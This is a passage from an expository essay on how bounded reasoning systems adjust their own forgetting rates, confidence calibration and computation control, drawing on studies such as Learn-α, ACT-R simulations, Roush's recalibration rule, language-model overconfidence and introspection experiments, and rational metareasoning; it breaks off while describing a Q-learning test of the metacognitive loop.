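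Running more copies takes more computation. With 10 experts and 45 copies, the reasoner must update 450 expert weights at each step instead of 10. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* also tunes the switching rate automatically, but its method needs memory of the order of nT, or about 10,000 numbers for the same problem. A reasoner with little computation to spare could run three or four copies and accept a coarser choice of rate.

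Monteleoni and Jaakkola tested Learn-α on a wireless device that sleeps to save energy but cannot receive data while asleep. The experts were ten fixed sleeping times between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the loss combined energy use with delay. On a four-hour record of real network traffic, the best switching rate was extremely low. Most other rates did worse than never switching, so a designer who guessed the rate would probably have chosen a poor one. The experiment used only one record, so the mathematical guarantee, which holds for any sequence, is stronger evidence.

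### The judgement Learn-α makes

The self-knowledge in Learn-α consists of one running score per copy. The top level can favour a slower forgetting rate just by comparing these scores, so it needs no model of why outbreaks end, how fixed share works or what a forgetting rate is. In Koch's terms this is a reflexive change, but only barely, because the system represents its own mechanism as a list of scores.

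Even this modest judgement requires the reasoner to learn the true outcome often enough to score its predictions, and one loss function must suit every copy. The clinic program could run copies with half-lives of 7, 30 and 90 days, but if the patients with severe pneumonia never report back, it will choose the half-life that works best for the other patients.

The experts, the list of available rates, the loss function and the top-level update stay fixed. The top level never shares weight between copies, so it forgets nothing about their past performance. If diseases changed slowly for ten years and then began to change every month, the slow copies' long record of success would delay the move to a faster rate. Sharing weight at the top level would solve this, but that sharing would need its own rate, which someone would have to choose or a third level would have to learn.

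### Why forgetting can help even if nothing changes

A reasoner may benefit from forgetting in a stable world too, if it can't make full use of what it remembers. The psychologists Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig showed this in 2005 with simulations in ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference* (Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog, 2012) describes the simulations and their results.

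In ACT-R, each memory has an activation that determines whether the model can retrieve it and how fast. If the model met an item at times t₁ to tₙ ago, the base level of activation is

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{\,d}\right)$$

The decay rate d is zero or negative. At the usual value of −0.5, an encounter 100 days ago contributes a tenth as much as one a day ago. If d is 0, only the number of encounters matters.

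The model's task was to pick the larger of two German cities using the recognition heuristic. If it recognised only one, it chose that one, and otherwise it guessed. The model first learned about the cities from artificial environments that reflected how often an American newspaper mentioned them. The researchers matched its recognition rates to those of people, then varied d from 0 to −1 in steps of 0.01.

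| Decay rate d | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no forgetting) | 56% |
| −0.34 (best rate) | 63.3% |
| −0.5 (ACT-R's usual rate) | 61.3% |
| Close to −1 | Approaching chance (50%) |

Without forgetting, the model recognises too many cities and has to guess, but with too much forgetting it recognises too few. The heuristic applied most often at d = −0.28. When it applied, it was most often right at d = −1, because only the largest cities remained familiar. The best forgetting rate overall was close to −0.28, so forgetting helped mainly by letting the model use the heuristic more often.

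Forgetting also improved a related heuristic, which applies when the model recognises both cities and chooses the one whose name it retrieves faster. People can't reliably notice differences in retrieval time of less than 100 milliseconds. Forgetting lowers activation, which slows retrieval to a range where a small difference in activation produces a noticeable difference in retrieval time.

These results depend on ACT-R's assumption that people cannot inspect their own activations, just as they cannot observe how fast their neurons fire. A program that could read how many times it had encountered each city would have much less reason to forget. For a reasoner with this limit, a rough method of learning the rate of forgetting would have been good enough here, since any value between −0.13 and −0.56 gave more than 60% correct answers.

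The ACT-R model did not set its own decay rate. Schooler and colleagues also doubt that human forgetting evolved to serve these heuristics, because memory has many other uses. They find it more plausible that the heuristics arose to exploit forgetting that already existed. If so, people adapted their reasoning to their forgetting rate. A program whose memory is in its fixed core could do the same.

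There is some evidence that human memory adjusts the rate of forgetting for individual items. In a 1967 experiment, people studied pairs of words eight times, either all in one day or twice a day over four days. The one-day group remembered more immediately afterwards, but the four-day group remembered more eight days later. Words in *New York Times* headlines follow a similar pattern. A word that has appeared twice in quick succession is likely to appear again soon, but this likelihood falls steeply with time. It falls more slowly for words whose appearances were widely spaced. Memory seems to use the spacing of past uses to estimate how long an item will stay useful.

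### Too little memory for the world

Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, uses an economic model to give a more general reason for a reasoner to ignore information. The reasoner in the model must find out which of N possible states the world is in, but its memory can take only M values. The world never changes and signals about it keep arriving, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would eventually be certain of the truth.

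Suppose one of three equally likely viruses is causing this winter's coughs, and the program has three memory states. Each test result points to one virus, and is twice as likely if that virus is the cause as if another is. The program could remember which virus the latest result pointed to and guess that one, which would be right half the time.

The program could instead ignore the third virus and use all three memory states to tell the first two apart. One state would stand for confidence in the first virus, one for confidence in the second, and one for doubt. The program would move one state at a time and would rarely leave a confident state. It would be right nearly 80% of the time if the first or second virus was the cause, and never if the third was, for an average of about 53%. This is better than considering all three viruses, unless a test result is more than three times as likely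 under the virus it points to.

Leung proves that the best attainable reasoning comes close to the Bayesian ideal when N is small relative to M. The remaining loss shrinks exponentially as M/N grows. When N is large relative to M, the best strategy in some environments ignores certain possibilities completely. Keeping only the most recent signals is a poor use of memory in this model. If there are ten possible signals, a memory with 1,000 states can hold only the last three, whereas a better design would use the same states to record how strongly all the signals so far favour each possibility.

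The model covers only long-run performance, and the reasoner commits to its updating procedure before the first signal arrives. The model therefore shows what a bounded reasoner should aim for, but not how the reasoner could get there by changing itself.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They count a learner as forgetting if its predictions change, on average, when it trains on data it generated itself, since such data contains nothing new to it. Exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, but neural networks do, even when the source of their data stays the same. When the researchers varied the size of a network and a setting of its optimiser, the networks that learned most efficiently forgot a moderate amount.

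### Deleting rules as well as evidence

A reasoner that generates its own rules must also decide which to keep. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting and consolidation for incremental and cumulative knowledge acquisition systems*, built a system that scores each rule by how short it is and how much it explains, with a penalty for explaining examples of the wrong kind. The system is most likely to delete a rule when a better rule already covers the same examples. It moves rules with above-average scores into a protected store, where it can use them as background knowledge but cannot delete them without first demoting them.

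In the test, the system had to learn how chess pieces other than the pawn move on an empty board. It received 28 legal moves, 12 illegal moves and 60 candidate rules from a standard rule-learning program, in random order and with repeats. In the first run it had room for all 100 items and never deleted any. After 500 steps its protected store held nine rules, which covered nearly every kind of move but neither of the knight's two kinds.

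The researchers then limited the working memory to between 20 and 90 items. Whenever it was full, the system deleted up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the items, starting with those that had the lowest scores. They ran each of the 24 combinations ten times. Even with very little memory, the system almost always found the nine rules from the first run. In a typical run with a 60-item limit, where it could delete up to half the items at a time, it also found both knight rules and ran about ten times faster.

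The system ran faster because it had fewer rules to compare. The gain in accuracy is more doubtful. The system ignored repeats of an example it already had, but with forgetting it could delete an example, keep the credit the example had given to a rule, and count the example again when it reappeared. The rule for the king's diagonal moves had a support of 41 bits in the first run and 663 in the run with forgetting, although both runs drew on the same 28 legal moves. The knight rules may have reached the protected store partly because of this double counting.

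### Why a bad rate can be hard to detect

Learn-α can compare a slow rate with a fast one because it runs both copies, and the slow copy still has the evidence that the fast copy has lost. A reasoner with a single memory cannot make this comparison. Suppose the clinic program deletes every report after 7 days, and then misses a case of tuberculosis that a three-week-old X-ray report would have revealed. Its log will contain a wrong diagnosis, but nothing to connect it with the deleted report. A missing rule or an unusual patient could have produced the same entry.

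A program can discover that its memory is too long more easily than that it is too short. It can test a shorter memory by answering past questions again without its oldest reports and checking whether it does better, but it can't test a longer one with reports it no longer has. If it tuned its forgetting rate on such tests, it would find reasons to shorten its memory more easily than reasons to lengthen it, and might keep shortening it.

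To limit the damage, the chess system passes a deleted example's credit to the rules that explain it. But if it later deletes those rules too, some of the credit is lost. In one case that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues work through, half the original support is gone after four deletions, and the surviving rule looks weaker than its evidence warranted. Earlier deletions therefore affect the score used to decide what to delete next.

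Sanati and colleagues point out that a learner can also lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in its performance. During a year without measles, the clinic program could delete all its knowledge of the disease and score just as well until the next case arrived.

As a safeguard that uses few resources, the program could keep the title of each deleted report and count how often a rule tries to retrieve it. A high count would be a reason to forget more slowly. This would miss any report whose importance the program's rules don't detect. The program could also set aside 5 of its 100 places for randomly selected facts and hold them for a year. This would take up 5% of its working memory but provide some old evidence for testing a slower rate.

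## Correcting one's own confidence from a record of past errors

A log of past predictions can also tell a reasoner how far to trust its conclusions. Suppose the clinic program finds ten diagnoses in its log that it made with 90% confidence, and seven of them turned out to be right. From then on, whenever its rules give a confidence of 0.90, it could report 0.70. This is recalibration. The program's facts and inference rules stay the same, but it turns the same evidence into a different confidence for every later patient. (The doubt operation in NARS lowers the confidence of one belief at a time.)

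### Roush's rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush proposed a rule for such corrections in *Second Guessing* (2009). If P is the reasoner's confidence and PR is objective probability, the rule is

$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \ \text{and}\ PR(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big) = y$$

Suppose a reasoner has confidence x in a claim, and the claim is true with objective probability y when the reasoner has that confidence. Once the reasoner learns both facts, it should replace x with y. This correction can raise confidence as well as lower it. For example, a reasoner that is 90% confident should become more confident if it is right 99% of the time at that level, but should believe the claim is false if it is right only 10% of the time.

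Many accounts of ideal reasoning assume that a reasoner's confidence in q, given that its confidence in q is x, is x. Roush accepts this only if the reasoner has no information that x differs from the objective probability of q when the reasoner has that confidence.

Roush defends the rule using the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, a reasoner that knows the objective chance of q is y should have confidence y in q, unless it has evidence about q that bypasses the chance, such as having seen how a coin landed. Roush applies this to the reasoner itself. Being 90% confident is a state of the reasoner and, like a thermometer reading, has some objective correlation with the truth. A reasoner that knows this correlation and knows it is in that state therefore knows the chance of q.

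The proviso is the weak point. If the program has been right about 19 of 20 children and the current patient is a child, 0.70 is the wrong probability to use. The patient's symptoms raise a harder problem. They are evidence about the diagnosis, and an ideal reasoner could evaluate them correctly without consulting any record. The clinic program can't, because applying the same rules to the symptoms again would give 0.90 again.

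### Seven right out of ten

Roush's rule requires a value for y, and ten cases don't settle it. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, 0.70. A more cautious reasoner could begin with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its estimate is then

$$\frac{7+1}{10+2} \approx 0.67$$

The formula for expectation in NARS gives the same number when k = 2.

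The choice between the observed frequency and the cautious estimate hardly matters here. If the true rate is 0.70, a reasoner that keeps reporting 0.90 adds 0.04 to its average squared error, while one that reports 0.67 adds only about 0.001. The choice matters more when the record has no failures. After ten right out of ten, the observed frequency is 1.00 and the cautious estimate is 0.92. A reasoner that moved to 1.00 would be certain, and ordinary Bayesian updating could never lower its confidence again.

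The uniform prior leaves out any reason the program had for being 90% confident. A calibrated reasoner with 90% confidence in each of ten answers would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. If the program gave its original 90% the weight of ten earlier cases, nine of them right, its confidence would fall only to 16/20, or 0.80. With 70 right out of 100, the three methods give 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72.

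The program should also store the original 0.90 alongside the corrected value, so that it doesn't correct the same error twice. Suppose its log shows that diagnoses its rules rate at 0.70 are right half the time. If the program looked up its corrected value of 0.70 in that log, it would lower its confidence again, to 0.50.

Recalibration also doesn't show which three diagnoses are wrong, because all ten now get 0.70. Calibration is therefore separate from discriminatory power, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminatory power.

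### How reliable is the estimate of reliability?

The estimate of 0.67 is itself a judgement, so it could be wrong too. It seems to need its own correction, which would need another, and so on. David Hume argued in 1739 that each correction adds a new doubt, and that enough of them would leave no belief at all.

This doesn't follow, because doubt about a reliability estimate need not lower confidence. If the program thinks its true rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, its confidence should be 0.7, just as if it were sure of 0.7. A review can even raise confidence. Suppose the laboratory test that confirms the diagnoses is wrong 10% of the time, in either direction. An observed rate of 70% then implies a true rate of 75%. Even if every review lowered confidence, the reductions could get smaller each time. Reductions of 0.2, 0.02, 0.002 and so on would take confidence from 0.90 to about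 0.68 and no lower.

A bounded reasoner can't carry out endless reviews, however, so it needs to know when to stop. Roush's answer is, roughly, that a correction requires information. To correct its reliability estimate, the program would need evidence of how accurate such estimates have been. Without it, the program has no y to put into the rule, and the mere possibility of error doesn't provide one.

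This evidence runs out fast. Testing ten reliability estimates that each rest on ten cases takes at least 100 diagnoses, and testing that test in the same way takes at least 1,000. The clinic program would probably stop after one correction. Stopping there is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the program has too few cases to test it further.

### Treating one's reasoning as an instrument

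If a reasoner's confidence is like a thermometer reading, perhaps it should treat all its reasoning as the output of an instrument. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines how far this idea can go. Suppose an instrument reports either q or not-q and is right with probability r in both cases. If the prior probability of q is p, then after the instrument reports q it should be

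$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

If r is 0.5, this equals p, so a reading from a useless instrument changes nothing. Someone who sees a red wall and then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance should go back to what they believed before they looked.

The formula also shows how a track record can go out of date. With r = 0.7 and influenza in half of all patients, a diagnosis of influenza is right 70% of the time. If the share of patients with influenza falls to 20%, the same diagnosis is right only 37% of the time, although the program reasons as well as before. Recalibration therefore needs its own forgetting rate, or separate records of p and r.

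Schoenfield considers a pilot who must decide whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Her initial confidence that she does is 0.5. She reads the dials, knowing that they strongly support one answer or the other, and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes pilots no better than chance at such reasoning while everything seems normal to them. Although she has in fact reasoned well, many philosophers say that her confidence should return to 0.5.

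A standard Bayesian model doesn't give this result. Before the flight, the pilot would not have thought that the state of her brain affected what the dials indicate about the fuel. So if the dial readings make it likely that she has enough fuel, they make it just as likely when she has hypoxia. By the standards she had on the ground, her best plan is to ignore the warning.

The instrument model seems to solve this. The pilot starts with confidence 0.5 that the dial readings support "enough fuel". She reasons, notes her judgement that they do, and becomes more confident. When she learns that the judgement is worthless, she returns to 0.5, and her confidence that she has enough fuel falls too.

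Schoenfield argues that this model fails if the instrument is supposed to detect what it is rational to believe. If the pilot starts out 0.5 confident that the readings support "enough fuel", her confidence in having enough fuel, given the readings alone, should also be 0.5. But then the readings alone don't support "enough fuel", contrary to the description of the case. If she accepts this and says that only the readings together with her judgement support it, she should be nearly certain that the readings alone support neither answer. She then can't sensibly start at 0.5 on whether they support "enough fuel", or later judge that they do. In the model, "rational" describes both what the instrument measures and the rules for using it, and the two uses conflict.

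As a tentative alternative, Schoenfield distinguishes the pilot's instantaneous confidence, which she would report at once, from her reflective confidence, which she would report after careful thought. In her instantaneous judgments, the pilot treats her reflective confidence as an expert's opinion until she learns of the hypoxia. She then doubts one of her own processes, but not what rationality requires. Schoenfield presents this as a sketch, and it doesn't describe an ideal reasoner. But it fits a bounded one well, because the clinic program has no estimate of what a patient's symptoms indicate until it has run its rules.

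This approach also limits the regress that some critics raise, in which reading one's own instrument would require a second instrument to interpret the reading. Schoenfield replies that a reasoner can treat complex reasoning as an instrument without treating every inference that way. The clinic program, for example, would divide 7 by 10 without treating the division as an instrument reading.

### Three kinds of self-knowledge

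To recalibrate, a reasoner must know how often it errs. For self-modification, it also matters that the reasoner knows which part errs, for instance that a pneumonia rule is too strong or that an old report misled the program, and which change would help. Tracing a failure to a component is a problem for the control strategy, which the next section discusses.

A reasoner can have any one of these without the others. The program may trace the fault to a good rule it never reaches, but be unable to determine whether to move the rule up, delete the rules ahead of it or request more time. Learn-α can find a better forgetting rate without identifying what was wrong with the old one.

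### What people know about their errors

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, not knowing that the pairs were identical. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave position as a reason. In 2005 research on "choice blindness", people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Koch concludes that a mismatch between how a mind works and how it represents itself is not a marginal anomaly. These experiments concern whether people know what produced their judgements, and they didn't test whether people know how often they are wrong. The stocking experiment had no wrong answer to count.

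Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, tested whether people can tell their own errors from bad luck. Participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some periods the feedback depended on how close they came to the mole's centre, and in others it was random. The periods changed without warning, after 28 trials on average. After each hit, participants said whether the feedback reflected skill or chance. The 66 participants were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

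The 51 people whose data the researchers analysed further attributed good feedback to skill and bad feedback to chance more often than was justified. A computational model fitted to their answers suggests two causes. They gave more weight to good feedback, and they behaved as if hits counted as good within almost twice the real distance from the centre. The second cause mattered more, because the model fitted worst when the researchers fixed that distance at its true value. The inflated distance is inferred from the model, not measured directly.

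This bias could undo a recalibration. Suppose a reasoner with seven successes and three failures blames two of the failures on bad luck and leaves them out. Its record becomes seven out of eight, or 88%, so its original 90% confidence looks about right. The participants were also more confident after bad feedback in random periods than after bad feedback in skill periods, and their confidence was least informative when they had actually missed.

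### Language models predicting their own success

Most of the evidence on language models concerns whether they can recognize that they make errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

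The second experiment resembled Roush's situation. Models received nine offers of work contracts in a row. An accepted contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences and chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models could see their earlier contracts and results, and the researchers told them that a failure on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. Still, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose.

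Applying the cautious formula to the same results would have brought the estimates much closer to 50%. The models had the results they needed to correct their confidence but made too little use of them. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem. The higher profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, and little from better discrimination. However, a model received a contract's outcome only if it accepted the contract, so one that became too pessimistic and declined everything would get no evidence of its error.

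In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a larger gap in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025),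 in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to predict other things about their own answers, such as whether they would refuse a question or find it difficult. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones were not consistently better.

A single correction may not suit all of an agent's work. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search, which return noisy evidence, make agents systematically overconfident. An agent that pooled its results across tools would lower its confidence too little after a web search and too much elsewhere. The researchers identified this source of error; the agents did not find it themselves.

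*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) moves in the same direction with a separately trained program that examines an agent's whole sequence of steps before estimating its chance of success. The estimate is still a single number for the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a reason to prefer such a number. An agent can solve a long task in many ways, so there may be no fact about whether a particular step was correct, even when the final outcome is clear. If so, sometimes no observer can know which part errs.

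### Language models reporting their internal states

Other experiments test whether a model can detect a change to its own internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of Claude models as they responded to a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Adding the same patterns didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree probably doesn't explain the result.

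Another of his tests resembles choice blindness experiments. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that answer, the model described the word as intended. It was apparently checking its earlier internal activity, which the injection had altered.

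How well a model detects an injection depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters reported an injection in 0.3% of trials with one and 0.2% of trials without. With a more informative prompt, detection rose to about 40%, with hardly any more false alarms.

In experiments that inject a concept into a model, models show some ability to notice the disturbance but less ability to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that when models named the wrong concept, their guesses were unrelated to the injected one. Correct identifications became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model answered, which suggests that the injection had been pushing the model to say the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which scores detection and identification separately, also reports that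 one can occur without the other. However, an injected thought is not a reasoning error, so even good detection would not show that a model can notice its own mistakes.

None of these studies directly tested whether a reasoner knows which change would help. The researchers themselves devised the bug-finding prompt and the prompt that improved detection. The contracts came closest, but there were only two options and the instructions nearly stated which policy was better. In the mole experiment, participants aimed closer to the centre after bad feedback whether they blamed skill or chance, although better aim could help only if the feedback depended on skill.

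## Changing what to compute next

AI researchers have developed two approaches to finding a better control strategy, which a program uses to choose what to compute next. A diagnostic program, for example, needs a strategy for choosing which rule to try first on the next patient, and an error rate of three in ten doesn't tell it which one to pick. In rational metareasoning, a program estimates how much a computation is worth before running it. With a metacognitive loop, a program works as usual until its results are worse than predicted, then tries to identify the cause and changes something.

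### What a computation is worth

Rational metareasoning treats a computation as an action that takes time and may lead to a better choice. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the theory around 1990 and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello.

Suppose the clinic program has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A is worth 10 on some scale of benefit. Treatment B is worth 9 on average, but its value for this patient is uncertain, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A slow computation would reveal B's exact value.

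Without the computation, the program chooses A. With it, the program switches to B if B turns out to be worth more than 10, which has a probability of 31%. In those cases B is better by 1.28 on average, so the expected gain is about 0.40. The exact calculation is

$$E[\max(B-10,\,0)] = \sigma\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big] = 2\,(0.352 - 0.5\times 0.309) \approx 0.40$$

σ is the standard deviation, z is the gap between the treatments divided by σ (0.5 in this case), and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The computation is worthwhile only if it uses time worth less than 0.40 on the same scale. In 69% of cases it doesn't change the choice of treatment, so the time is wasted.

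For any single computation c, the value is

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c) = E\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where μᵢ is the current estimate of what option i is worth and μᵢ′ is the estimate after the computation. The full value of a computation also includes the gains and costs of any further computations that the program would go on to make.

The value of examining an option depends on which other options are available. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either reduces the payoff by 0.2. With only these two options, it is better to examine the first. If a third option with a known value of 1 becomes available, it is better to examine the second, because the program can now choose the third if the second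 turns out to be worth only 0.25. A control strategy that always tries its rules in the same order therefore can't be ideal.

Hay and colleagues also tested an approximate version of the theory on the game of Go. Many Go programs then chose a move by simulating thousands of games. UCT, the standard method for deciding what to simulate, tends to avoid moves that look bad, as if a simulated loss were a real one, although simulating a bad move takes about as long as simulating a good one. The researchers modified a program called Pachi to choose which move to simulate using an upper limit on the value of the information it would gain. It could also stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The researchers chose the stopping threshold by trying several, so the program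 didn't have to work out for itself how much benefit would justify another simulation.

### The cost of deciding what to compute

The treatment example is easy because one computation answers the question. More often a computation gives only part of the answer, and its value depends on what the program would compute next. To find the exact value, the program has to work backwards from every state of knowledge it could reach.

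Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, studied a problem in which each option succeeds with an unknown probability and each computation simulates one option once. With up to 24 simulations, there are 20,475 possible records of successes and failures for two options and about 131 million for five. They also studied a planning problem in which the program had to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree. A tree three steps deep has 15 places, each good, bad or still unknown, so there are about 14 million possible states of knowledge. A tree four steps deep has more than 600 trillion. They calculated the best strategy only for trees of two and three steps, because the next size would have taken much longer than six hours.

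Even a quick calculation could be too slow for the clinic program, because choosing rules leaves less time to try them. Calculating first whether the choice is worth the time doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation takes time too. At some point the program must follow a procedure without checking whether it is worth the time.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best strategy makes, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. Perfect information about treatment B is worth 0.40, so if the program could learn about B only through small computations with a penalty of 0.05 each, it should make at most eight on average. In some problems, a particular run could still last much longer because favourable and unfavourable results keep cancelling out.

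### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. Hay and colleagues show that a reasoner using this shortcut never continues computing when the best strategy would stop. But it often stops too early.

Suppose the value of treatment B is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 3.5 or 5.5, and examining either part subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. If the first part is 5.5, the estimate for B rises from 9 to 10, which is no better than A. Examining the first part gains nothing by itself, so a program using the shortcut stops. But B is worth 11 if both parts are 5.5. The program could examine the second part only if the first is 5.5, which would subtract 0.15 from the payoff on average. It would have a one in four chance of gaining 1, so its expected net gain would be 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.

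In tree search, a computation changes the program's estimates and also makes new computations possible. For example, a chess program that examines a move can then examine the replies to it. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that the shortcut also misses this effect of opening up new computations.

### Learning a control strategy in advance

Callaway and colleagues avoid most of the calculation by learning an approximation. If more computation never makes the expected decision worse, the gain from a computation, before costs, lies between its one-step gain and the gain from perfect information. Their program mixes these quantities:

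$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}(c) = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1(c) + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI} + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c) - w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

VOI₁ is the one-step gain, VPI is the gain from knowing everything, and VPI-sub is the gain from knowing everything relevant to computation c. Before the program is used, an optimiser tries different weights for these gains on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps the weights that give the best average result after subtracting a penalty for computing.

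On the problem with two to five options, the learned strategy averaged 0.6535, compared with 0.6596 for the best possible strategy. The one-step shortcut scored 0.60, and a program that always deliberated for as long as possible scored 0.20. On the planning trees small enough to solve exactly, the learned strategy reached 98.4% of the best possible score.

An analysis of the simpler problem of when to stop deliberating suggests why the mixture works. When the penalty for each computation was very small, the exact value of a computation depended heavily on the value of perfect information. When the penalty was large, the one-step gain minus the penalty was enough to predict the computation's value perfectly. This makes sense because, when only one computation is worth running, a program loses nothing by assuming that its next computation is its last.

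Most of the computation for metareasoning now happens during training. In a hypothetical emergency, an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Simulating the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, whereas the learned strategy takes 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. This strategy led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. The clinic program would benefit less because its computations are much shorter. If it took 3 milliseconds to choose each rule, it would have time for 18 rules instead of 20.

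In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) calls a choice explicitly rational if the reasoner calculates and compares the alternatives, and implicitly rational if the reasoner reaches the best alternative some other way, such as by copying a well-informed companion. He writes that AI researchers normally prefer implicitly rational procedures because they expect them to need less computation.

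### Applying a rule and changing it

A program that calculates the value of each computation uses the same formula every time, so it isn't modifying itself. MYCIN wasn't modifying itself either when it followed its meta-rules.

Training the weights does change the control strategy. Callaway and colleagues ran the training before they tested the program, so this was self-modification only if the optimiser counts as part of the system. If the clinic program trained its own weights overnight on the day's patients, it would clearly be modifying itself, though the optimiser and the quantities in the formula would stay fixed. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) had already suggested a similar use of spare time in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*. Their program would analyse its problem-solving offline, giving the most weight to the problems it expects to face, to help it decide under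 time pressure later.

To use either the formula or the training, a program needs a measure of how long its computations take and how far they are likely to change its estimates. In the treatment example, the standard deviation of 2 measures the likely change. An overconfident program that set it to 1 would value the computation at 0.08 instead of 0.40, and would often stop computing too soon. Callaway and colleagues assume that the program has an exact model of its own computations, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The clinic program would have to estimate both quantities from a log of how long each rule took and how often it changed the leading diagnosis.

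### The metacognitive loop

A program that cannot predict which computations will be useful may still be able to detect that it is doing badly. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis (2005) propose a three-step loop in which the program detects a violated expectation, assesses what kind of problem it is, and puts a response in place.

In one example of the loop, a program is waiting for a friend at a restaurant. It expects to see the friend at noon, so at that time it adds the belief that the friend is there. It doesn't see the friend, so it also adds the belief that the friend is not there. It then uses an inference rule to record that the two beliefs contradict each other. The program looks up this type of anomaly in a list, finds "missed appointment", and picks a response such as phoning the friend. If nothing in the list matches, it can ask for help, try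 something at random or give up.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Anderson and Perlis use active logic, in which each inference takes one step of time and only conclusions that the program has already drawn can affect it. The program therefore has a chance to set the contradictory beliefs aside before it draws many bad conclusions from them. Tracking time also helps keep the loop from getting stuck, because working on a problem for too long without progress counts as another anomaly.

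Anderson, Oates and colleagues argue in *The metacognitive loop I* (2006) that a program can monitor its own performance more easily than it can monitor the world. The world is too large to model completely, and the program can't know in advance which changes will matter. But a change that matters will often show up in the program's results.

### A learner whose rewards change

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that learned by trial and error to find rewards in two opposite corners of an 8 × 8 grid. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each square and updates it after every move. It took the action with the highest value 95% of the time and a random action otherwise.

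After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the program make another 10,000. They tried 22 changes and ran each 20 times. The smallest swapped rewards of 19 and 21, which hardly affected the best route from any square. The largest swapped rewards of 10 and −10, so the program had to learn to go the opposite way from every square. The researchers measured performance as the average reward per move, divided by the most an ideal program could earn.

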